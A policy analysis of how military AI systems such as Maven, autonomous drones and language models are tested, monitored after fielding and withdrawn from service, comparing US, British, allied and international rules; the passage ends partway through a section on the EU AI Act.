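# Measuring and monitoring military AI in use, and stopping it when it fails

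## What counts as performance in use, and why can it differ from test results?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need a person's judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite image or choosing which aircraft should attack it. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which developers don't write out rules but run a program (the model) through many examples and correct it until its answers are right often enough. Before a defence organisation fields such a system, it holds formal trials, known as test and evaluation. Performance in use is how well the fielded system and its operators do their task together under real operating conditions. A system can do well in trials and badly in the field, for several unrelated reasons.

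More testing narrows the gap between test results and performance in use but doesn't close it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The range of possible inputs is too large, and a very small change in an input can produce a sharply different output. The department also has many AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department.

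### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines several platoons operating autonomous armed drones in one region for a month. No one confirms individual strikes, so when a drone's software mistakes a civilian for a fighter, the drone attacks the civilian.

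A decision-support system informs or recommends military decisions, which people then make. The American example is Maven, a name used for both a project and its products. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to troops. It produced computer-vision models, which find and label objects in images and video, and the Maven Smart System, a platform that takes in those models' detections among other inputs. The platform is built on software from the data company Palantir.

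*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how US forces use the platform to carry out a strike. The platform combines data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 sources in 2024. Computer vision models scan satellite or drone footage and put a yellow box around a possible target, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a detection, the platform proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, showing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same system. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets, on average at least one every minute and a half.

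The third kind is the general-purpose language model, which produces text for any purpose in response to a written request. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon, which has called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, launched a version of OpenAI's ChatGPT for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff use it through GenAI.mil, a portal that also offers Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the portal offers Grok as well. More than 3 million people are eligible to use the portal, and more than 2 million did so in one week, according to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

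These kinds overlap. Maven includes language-model tools, which have run on Anthropic's Claude. A former Maven technology chief quoted by CSIS described such models looking for patterns across thousands of detections. A language model that fills in travel forms may be closely related to one that helps choose targets.

### The life of an image-recognition system

Many people and organisations work on a system like Maven's vision models. Development starts with people marking the objects of interest in a great many images, and the model learns from these labels. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over this work from the Pentagon's intelligence office. According to MeriTalk (2022), the handover included the labelled data, the algorithms, the means of testing them and the platform. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*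 dates the handover to January 2023. Labelling is expensive. Federal News Network (2024) reported that NGA expected a single labelling competition, covering its AI work in general, to have a ceiling of more than $700 million.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the general American rules for operational testing, meaning trials under conditions close to those of real use. It divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the same thing. The fourth, the independent test set, includes examples unlike the training data. An operational test agency withholds it from the developers, together with a trusted agent whom the programme manager (the official who runs the purchase) helps to appoint. Developers who had seen this set could tune the model to it,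 even without meaning any harm. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, such as ChatGPT.

NGA started a pilot scheme that accredits image-recognition models (NGA, 2024). Its assessors evaluate the methodology and robustness of a programme's development and test procedures, but a model produced by sound procedures can still perform badly over particular terrain. Software also needs a separate authority to operate on the department's networks.

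Once the models are in the field, no single organisation controls the whole system. NGA produced the vision models, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences, Palantir integrates the software, and the military commands use it. In a March 2026 memo, the deputy secretary of defence ordered all oversight of the platform moved to the Chief Digital and AI Office. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the memo also set the end of the fiscal year as the deadline for making the platform a formal programme of record. The operators are new to the platform. In the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, the official in charge of the training plan says that fielding is moving so fast that training has to catch up. The standard course for operators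 is planned to last eight hours.

An updated model may need new test data and a new round of validation, so a programme has to keep the test teams it would once have disbanded after fielding. Albon (2023) reports, for example, that NGA had not typically trained its models to recognise destroyed equipment until the war in Ukraine made wrecks relevant. The agency then began training on them, and in the same period its director spoke of a refined test process and better location of targets, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA working with combatant commands to integrate ‘Maven’ AI capabilities into workflows* (2023).

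Retirement is less clear-cut. When a new version replaces an old one, the programme has reason to keep the old one, because the Department of Defense manual provides for a return to earlier versions if the new one does not work as intended. Whole systems are also retired. The Pentagon's AI chief counted "six, eight, ten" that Maven has replaced. Withdrawal from service is the abrupt form of retirement, in which one unit, or every unit, is ordered to stop using a system or a version of it.

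### Why results change after testing

The wrecks in Ukraine are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, describes another example. Developers made the existing algorithms for uniform seabeds with little marine life, but in coastal waters crowded with animals, the algorithms cannot reliably tell a target from clutter.

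Shift can also occur when every object is familiar and only the proportions change. In an invented example, a model detects 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On a test set of 5,000 military vehicles and 5,000 other objects, it raises 4,550 alerts, of which 4,500 are correct. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore 99%. In a district with 100 military vehicles and 9,900 other objects, it raises 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so precision drops to 48% even though the model's two error rates are the same. An officer who expects the 99% from the test report will be badly misled, and will find out only by obtaining the ground truth, meaning what was really there, for a good number of alerts.

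Performance in use can also differ from test results because an enemy deliberately looks for a model's weak spots. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, points out that a commercial vehicle can be made up to resemble a military truck and that fighters may wear no uniform, so near-perfect accuracy in a clean test is weak evidence of accuracy on the battlefield. Callahan works for Scale AI, a vendor in this market, though the point hardly depends on that. Average accuracy is the wrong measure against an opponent who adapts, since the opponent will try to supply more of the rare inputs on which the model fails. The Department of Defense guidebook accordingly recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with testers who hunt for failures measuring the worst case.

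Operators can also change how a system is used, usually because they find it useful and give it new tasks. Maven began as a bridge between intelligence and operations, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgeting. A test of target detection is no evidence of how well a system plans munitions. Language models have this problem from the first day, because people routinely use them for tasks their makers never trained them to do. The way people phrase a request can also affect performance. In a second imagined case from Kwik, officers consult a language model about targets after it has passed its tests. Under pressure, they phrase their questions urgently, and the model's answers shift towards speed and away from accuracy, so that civilians end up among the approved targets. Testers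 might have caught this by simulating stress, but Kwik doubts that this would have been reliable, since people who know they are in a simulation may write differently.

Software updates can also make performance in use differ from test results, because they change the system that was tested. Retraining a vision model on wrecks might make it worse at telling a damaged tank from a working one. Even repeating the training on identical data can produce a different model, as the Department of Defense manual notes, and so can compressing a model to fit the computer on a particular vehicle. Tight schedules make these changes harder to check. Tom's Hardware reports a $99.7 million US Navy contract, prompted by Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, for software that would let underwater drones learn to recognise new mines in days instead of months. If retesting still takes months, the Navy will have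 to either delay the new version or deploy it with little evidence of how well it performs.

In a fifth case, nothing changes. The drones in Kwik's story kill several civilians because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from one specific angle, triggers a false identification. The testers had included typical regional dress but missed that angle, so the drones already had the fault when they passed. Faults like this can hide between test points because machine-learning models do not always degrade smoothly. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but no theory predicts where the abrupt changes lie for most learned models. The drones' error rate may have been constant throughout, so a check for drift could miss the fault, and the original test result needs correcting. Every drone with the same software has the same fault, which is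 why several platoons in the story report similar incidents and why Kwik wants reviews to continue after fielding.

### Model, system and team

So far "performance" has meant three things: how well the model does alone, how well it does inside the weapon or platform that carries it, and how well the machine and its operators do together. American testers are supposed to examine all three. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate with operational performance.

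A vision model may correctly label a rocket launcher while the platform attaches the wrong coordinates or shows a day-old image of a launcher that has since moved. The model's label would be scored as correct even though the system's output is useless for finding the launcher.

The people using a system can make up for its weaknesses or waste its strengths. In the district above, the software produced 189 alerts, 99 of them false. Analysts with time to look might throw out 95 of the false alerts and mistakenly discard two real ones, leaving 92 targets, of which 88 (96%) are genuine. Hurried analysts who use the same software but approve whatever appears in a yellow box will pass on all 189, and fewer than half will be genuine.

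A good result for the team can also hide the AI's mistakes. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people, in a US Army corps using Maven, matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000 staff during a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. The comparison measures efficiency, but not how often the vision models were right or how many of their errors the 20 people caught.

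### Four questions for any set of rules

Rules for a system in service have to deal with all of this, and four questions bring out how far they do.

1. What do they measure? A requirement to track "performance" could mean the model's accuracy, the platform's output or the decisions that people reach with it.
2. Who does the measuring? Developers know the model best and have a stake in the answer. The unit in the field sees the failures but may lack the ground truth, and an independent tester may have gone home after the trials.
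3. What result triggers action? Monitoring, the continuing collection and review of data after fielding, can go on indefinitely without consequence unless someone has set a threshold, a value fixed in advance whose breach requires a stated response.
4. Who can stop the system? An operator may be able to override one output, rejecting or reversing it, or to disengage or deactivate the machine at hand. Neither step reaches the other units running the same faulty version, and for that someone must have the authority to withdraw it from service.

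## What do national defence rules require once a system is in service?

American and British rules both require someone to monitor a fielded AI system and to retest it after changes. Neither country's main published texts set a figure, such as an error rate, at which a system must be withdrawn from service. British policy comes closer to setting one. It requires each project to define its own performance targets, and a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must be taken out of use pending a review. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a revision of the main directive on autonomous weapons and cancelled an earlier policy on AI in national security.

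### "Governable" AI

In February 2020 the US Secretary of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles, which require the department's AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, restates the principles and applies them to weapons. "Reliable" means that each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and that testing and assurance within those uses continue throughout its life. "Governable" means that engineers design the AI to detect and prevent unintended effects, and to let people "disengage or deactivate" a fielded system that behaves in unintended ways.

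This requirement is about design, so a drone with a working off switch meets it even if nobody watches the drone closely enough to know when to use the switch. The principle also leaves open who decides that behaviour is unintended. That is a hard question with machine learning, because developers expect a certain share of wrong answers. The model that raised more false alerts than real ones in a district with few military vehicles had the same error rates there as in its tests, so its engineers could fairly say it was working as intended.

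GAO describes a 2022 plan that divided the work of applying the principles into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices across the department. The Chief Digital and AI Office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out, so the organisation that wants to use a system is often also responsible for applying the principles to it.

### Directive 3000.09: limits on the weapon

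Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The duties described below come from the January 2023 text, and a revision could alter any of them.

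A week after the signing, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego asked how the department would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

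The directive requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. The tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must either end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. For example, a drone sent to find a radar inside a ten-kilometre box within half an hour must break off or contact an operator if it has found nothing by then. If the enemy is jamming its radio link, it can only break off.

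This safeguard has the great advantage of working without anyone measuring performance. But it catches only failures that the machine can detect itself, such as leaving its permitted area or running out of time. In Kwik's hypothetical case, drones mistake civilians for fighters because of a clothing pattern. The safeguard might not stop them, because they could be inside their area and within their time limit at every strike.

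### Directive 3000.09: monitoring after fielding

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees operational testing across the department, sets standards for collecting data after fielding and for each programme's monitoring. The service or agency that owns the weapon must provide for that monitoring. The Chief Digital and AI Office also monitors and evaluates the AI in weapons and advises the defence secretary on it.

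The department's latest budget request would cut funding for one of the two central offices, the test director's, by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The other, the Chief Digital and AI Office, reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, GAO reports. That under secretary is also one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development.

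The directive gives monitoring a narrow purpose, which is to help the owning service find out when a change in the system's design or operating environment calls for more testing. The testing is meant to maintain sufficient confidence that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist outside interference. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a vision model labels a bus as a missile launcher, an analyst approves the label, and a semi-autonomous missile hits the bus, the operator did mean to hit that object. On a literal reading the engagement was therefore intended, although the bus might still count as collateral damage. A programme that counts unintended engagements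 would have to decide how to classify such cases before its count was meaningful.

Before most autonomous weapons enter service, three senior officials must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the operating environment, in the incoming data and in how people use the weapon. That covers distribution shift and operators finding new tasks for a system, but it doesn't obviously cover a fault that was there from the start, because nothing has changed. The officials must also see proof that engineers can reprogramme the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in later operations, though someone has to notice that behaviour first.

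### Directive 3000.09: triggers and the power to stop

After the initial operational trials, the programme collects data on the system as the test director requires, and any later change to the weapon goes through testing to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. The tests depend partly on how the change affects the system's operating states. A drone, for example, might have states for patrolling, tracking and attacking. If an update adds a new state, testers have to examine how the system behaves in it. If an update alters which states can follow which, such as by letting the drone go from patrolling straight to attacking, the whole system may need another round of operational testing. Substantial changes can also mean that the weapon needs senior approval again.

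All of these triggers are events. A fall in performance without such an event triggers nothing, because the directive sets no performance threshold. It does mention "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but only in a list of research and development priorities that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is to oversee, so in 2023 the department still regarded thresholds as something to be developed. The directive's definition of failure is no more exact. Programmes must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the definition adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That qualification is sensible, since a weapon could avoid every unintended engagement by never firing, but somebody still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

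The directive requires that trained operators have clear procedures for switching off a weapon's functions. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive does not require this of every autonomous weapon. Combatant commanders, who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations, must use weapons in line with their testing and approval. A commander who learns that conditions have moved outside those limits therefore has a reason to stop using the weapon. The directive has no procedure for the officials who approved a weapon to withdraw their approval.

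The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers the check for a monitoring regime, so a weapon rushed into a war could enter service without anyone having verified that the regime exists. It doesn't cover the owning service's general duty to monitor, which is in a different part of the directive. That duty is also the only monitoring requirement for weapons that never need a senior review, such as semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

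### Software that is not a weapon

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and it is unclear whether the Maven Smart System is a weapon system. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon covers functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators and ranking them, all of which Maven does. But the definition concerns weapon systems that use autonomy for those functions, and Maven is a platform that feeds many different weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, and for changing the official definition to match. Tan (July 2026) also favoured an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, on the ground that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons"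 means.

How a system must be monitored depends heavily on whether it counts as a weapon system. If the department classed Maven as one, the test director's standards for data collection after fielding would apply, and Maven's owner would have to watch for changes in its environment. Otherwise, Maven depends on more general rules, such as the department's 2024 manual on operational testing. That manual does not yet cover generative AI, so the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that staff use for paperwork fall outside both the manual and the weapon-system rules.

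An earlier policy covered more than weapons. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for governing AI in national security. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes the framework as a set of concrete steps for protecting rights and liberties, with a list of prohibited uses. The framework also required agencies to monitor, assess and mitigate the risks of their AI. ExecutiveGov reports that NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", so the framework is almost certainly no longer in force.

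NSPM-11 contains a standard for systems in service. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as assuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability, but gives no measure for any of these. More detail may come from the policies that the memorandum orders officials to write. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) lists a new governance policy for AI in national security systems among the tasks with deadlines, and describes the memorandum as a whole as shifting priority from governance to speed of adoption.

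### The January 2026 strategy

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that the defence secretary issued in January 2026, also favours speed. It requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release, and it allows a "Barrier Removal Board" to waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. Directive 3000.09 is one such requirement, but it has its own waiver procedure, so it is uncertain whether the board could waive the directive's monitoring duties.

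The 30-day target can also make it harder to measure how often a model is wrong, because a unit needs time to gather enough checked cases. If a new model arrives every month or two, the unit's record describes a model it no longer uses.

The strategy does call for metrics, which GAO describes as assessing the impact of new AI capabilities on the mission. In principle this is the right thing to measure, since it covers the people as well as the model, but the results depend on what counts as impact. In the case of the 189 alerts, a metric of targets per hour would rank the hurried analysts, who approved them all, far ahead of the careful ones, who passed on 92. A metric of genuine targets struck, with a penalty for wrong ones, would probably reverse the order, but the department could calculate it only if someone later established what had really been there.

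The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI". The term had previously meant the department's approach to applying the 2020 principles, from design through use, so that people could trust its systems. According to GAO's summary, it now means using models free from usage-policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications, and a model's objectivity becomes a primary criterion for buying it. Usage policies are a supplier's restrictions on what customers may do with a model, and the department and its suppliers are in dispute over them.

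The old meaning of Responsible AI involved continuing work for as long as a system was in use. The new definition requires freedom from a supplier's restrictions, which a lawyer can confirm by reading the contract, without any data from the field. A model could meet this definition and still be wrong half the time. The 2020 principles have survived the change, at least on paper. GAO's report of October 2026 still defines Responsible AI by reference to them, and Directive 3000.09 makes them binding for AI in weapons.

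### What Congress may add

The rules described so far are executive policy, which a later secretary or president can rewrite. Congress can make duties more durable through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. As a preparatory step, the act for fiscal year 2026 ordered a cross-functional team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models.

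The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026, in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association lists the features that the draft would require of autonomous weapons and military AI:

- supervision by human operators, with methods for intervening or terminating
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
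- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up an incident repository covering system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records and the repository would fill a gap. An investigator who wants to know why a drone attacked the wrong person needs the data the drone had at that moment, and an analyst who wants to know whether several platoons have met the same fault needs their reports in one place. Near misses are valuable because they usually far outnumber disasters. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would not set a level of performance below which a system has to stop. It would also make the test director, whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut, responsible for ensuring that systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions.

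None of this is law yet, and the June provisions will bind the department only if the enacted text keeps them. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version negotiated with the House. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous systems that protect against small drones.

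### Britain: JSP 936

Britain has put weapons, decision-support systems and language models under one policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, applies to object-recognition software, planning tools, autonomous systems and language models used in human resources. It excludes common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the risk from the material they produce is low. Whether a targeting platform counts as a weapon therefore matters much less in Britain, because the duty to monitor applies either way. The policy uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for recommended good practice.

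Two of the compulsory duties concern monitoring. Staff must monitor the operating environment to check that the system is still within its "operational design domain", the conditions in which it has shown acceptable performance. They must also monitor the AI's performance to check that it remains acceptable for the operational requirements. The American directive has a close counterpart to the environment check but nothing as direct as the performance check, which is the one that could expose a fault present from the start. JSP 936 requires only that the rate of monitoring be "appropriate", which might mean hourly for a drone in combat and every few months for a logistics tool.

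The policy is firmer than anything on the American side about defining an acceptable level of performance. Each project must set performance targets for its AI components in the operating context and demonstrate that the components meet them, with a degree of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where the AI replaces people or older software, the project must consider whether the existing targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may apply the "globally at least equivalent" principle, which requires the new system to do at least as well overall as what it replaces. This gives a project a practical starting point, provided that someone measured the analysts' performance before the software replaced them. But because the comparison is of overall performance, a model could match the analysts on average and still do much worse than them at night.

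The compulsory targets apply to AI components, so a project can comply with a figure for the model alone. The policy covers the people around the model mainly through recommendations. When AI supports important or risky decisions, a subject-matter expert should carry out additional checks on its output. When a system advises an operator, the project should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much the AI may influence the decision. Following these recommendations would come close to measuring the human and the machine as a team, but they do not require that measurement.

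JSP 936 has the strongest stopping rule of all these texts. Deployment must halt safely when an AI system presents unacceptable ethical risks, for instance because severe harm is occurring or significant negative impacts are imminent. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, for example, "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". The rule covers withdrawing the system itself, which goes further than letting an operator override one output. However, it does not identify who gives the order or link the acceptable bounds to the performance targets, so a unit whose model has fallen a few points below its target could argue that the model is still within bounds.

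Suppose a vision model had a target of 90% precision, and checks in a new district measured 48%. Under JSP 936, the project would have missed a target it was obliged to set, and its staff would struggle to justify keeping the model in use. If the model were part of a weapon, Directive 3000.09 would treat the new district as a change in the operating environment, which could lead to more testing, but nothing in the directive would rule out a precision of 48%.

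The British policy also requires every major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that all its AI projects have appropriate assurance. UK Defence Journal reported in 2025 that all of them had appointed one. The American directive has no single equivalent post. When a system passes from a development organisation to the one that will operate it, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk, because responsibility can easily be lost in the handover. Each organisation's executive board sends a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

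The risk rating for a use of AI determines who must approve it. The rating combines the impact of a risk with its likelihood, after allowing for the controls in place. The organisation concerned handles minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of physical force gets special attention whatever its rating. Risk management must continue throughout a system's life, so bad results in the field could lead to a higher rating and involve more senior people, but no particular result obliges anyone to raise the rating.

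The rules on updates are close to the American ones but a little more specific about what can go wrong. After retraining, testers must check the system's old abilities as well as its new ones. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it had learned while learning something else.

The ministry's cover note describes the policy as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that cannot comply with a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the additional risk, and older systems need to align only as far as possible. The second part of *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available in mid-2025, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strict the ratings are. Suppliers can use the Defence AI Centre's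 public handbook for practitioners as a guide. The law firm Burges Salmon concludes from the handbook that AI risks and obligations change over time and need continuous management. The ministry must review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

### India, China and Russia

India's armed forces launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. The launch announcement presented the framework's five principles (reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy) as criteria for judging whether a system deserves trust. The armed forces could apply these criteria both when deciding whether to buy a system and in repeated checks in the field, but the announcement gave no schedule for checks and no result that would end a system's use.

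China and Russia have mostly set out their positions in papers for international talks, which state policy but do not instruct their own forces. A Chinese position paper from December 2021 on military AI supports human control over weapon systems and the ability of people to suspend them at any time. In 2022 China proposed a category of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined partly by nobody being able to terminate them once they have started. Russia has listed several possible means of control, including limits on targets, duration and area, and timely human intervention to deactivate a weapon, but insists that each state should choose its own. Both countries' language on stopping a single weapon is close to that of Directive 3000.09. The papers do not establish who in either army would measure performance after fielding.

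### The rules compared

Neither Directive 3000.09 nor JSP 936 specifically assigns anyone to collect ground truth. Without it, most of the entries under "What it measures" would stay blank in practice.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | What it measures | Who measures | What triggers action | Who can stop the system | Metric or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Ethical Principles, 2020; in force | Reliability within defined uses | Services and agencies, under central guidance | Unintended behaviour | Unnamed; the system must allow disengagement or deactivation | None |
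| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, 2023 text; revision ordered in June 2026 | Changes in design, environment, data and use; confidence in avoiding unintended engagements | The owning service, to the test director's standards | A change, which leads to more testing | Operators, for the weapon at hand; no procedure for withdrawal from service | Requires monitoring; leaves thresholds to future research |
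| US national security AI framework, 2024; rescinded in June 2026 | Risks of AI uses | The agency using the AI | No longer applies | No longer applies | No longer applies |
| US AI strategy, January 2026; in force | Impact on the mission | The department | Delivery deadlines | Not a subject of its main provisions | Calls for a kind of metric, with no threshold |
| Senate draft of the 2027 defence act, as the Arms Control Association describes it; not law | Failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Operators receive monitoring data; a repository collects incidents | No performance trigger | Human operators, through intervention or termination | Requires data and records; no threshold |
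| Ministry of Defence JSP 936, 2024; review due in November 2026 | Performance of the AI, and whether it is still within its approved conditions | Project and operating staff; a senior officer answers for assurance | Behaviour outside acceptable bounds, or unacceptable risk | Unnamed; the system must come out of use until reviewed | Each project must set its own targets; no common figure |
| India's trustworthy AI framework, 2024 | Five principles, including reliability and robustness | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Criteria for evaluation; no threshold announced |
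| Chinese and Russian papers for international talks | No measure of performance in use | Not stated | Not stated | People, through suspension or deactivation | None |

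## What do alliances, treaty talks and civilian standards add?

International agreements on military AI deal mostly with switching systems off and include very little on how to tell when that is needed. NATO's principles and a declaration led by the United States both call for a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither sets a performance threshold or lets an outside body order a system out of service. The European Union's AI Act has monitoring duties, reporting deadlines and powers of withdrawal, but it exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes. In September 2026, talks on autonomous weapons produced an agreed list of elements for a possible treaty, but in November governments put off deciding whether any of it will be binding.

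### NATO's principles

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021, with its first AI strategy. Callahan lists them as lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle calls for "testing and assurance" within well-defined uses throughout a system's life cycle, including through NATO or national certification. Under the governability principle, allies must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to take steps such as "disengagement or deactivation" when a system shows unintended behaviour.

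This is nearly the wording of the American principles of 2020, and it has the same weakness. A model can be wrong more often than right without doing anything its engineers would call unintended. The principles also leave each ally to decide for itself who does the testing and who gives the order to deactivate.

Certification could add a check by someone outside the organisation that wants the system, which the national rules mostly lack. NATO defence ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it hoped to finish by the end of that year. NATO presented the standard as a way for companies and institutions to ensure that new projects comply with international law and the alliance's values. But a certificate describes a project as it was when it was assessed, so it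 is weak evidence of performance in use unless it lapses when the software changes or the system moves to new terrain.

Allies who share software have a practical reason to monitor it together, because a fault in it affects everyone who runs it. NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. If one country's analysts noticed that a model was confusing snow-covered tractors with howitzers, they could warn the others, but the six principles do not require them to.

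### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. The declaration isn't legally binding. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain but not China, Russia or India.

The declaration covers all military AI, so it applies to a targeting platform whether or not the platform counts as a weapon. It calls on endorsing states to rigorously test and assure the safety, security and effectiveness of these systems throughout their lives. States should also be able to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

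Its one explicit reference to monitoring is narrower. For AI that learns or updates continuously, states should use "processes such as monitoring" to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. This doesn't cover a model that stays the same while the war changes, although distribution shift can ruin its results just as thoroughly. A government could reasonably read the general duty of life-cycle testing as covering this case, but it could also read that duty as requiring only a test every few years.

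The declaration was launched at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. REAIM is a separate series of meetings with its own documents, and it initially had broader support than the declaration, as both the United States and China backed its 2023 call to action. About 60 states endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the Seoul summit in 2024, but China did not. Under the blueprint, humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, and there should be safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences. The blueprint does not specify how to measure performance or what result would require use to stop.

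The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China, whose practice matters most, did not. According to Reuters, the declaration's 20 principles include robust testing, risk assessments, clear chains of command, and voluntary sharing of information about national oversight where national security allows. Sharing that information might eventually let one country compare its monitoring with another's.

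### What the EU requires of civilian AI

The EU AI Act has much more specific rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in policing, border control, hiring and critical infrastructure. Suppose a company sells a border agency software that detects people in drone footage. The company, as the provider, must state the software's accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. After the sale, it must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The agency, as the deployer, must monitor the system in operation and tell the provider what it finds.

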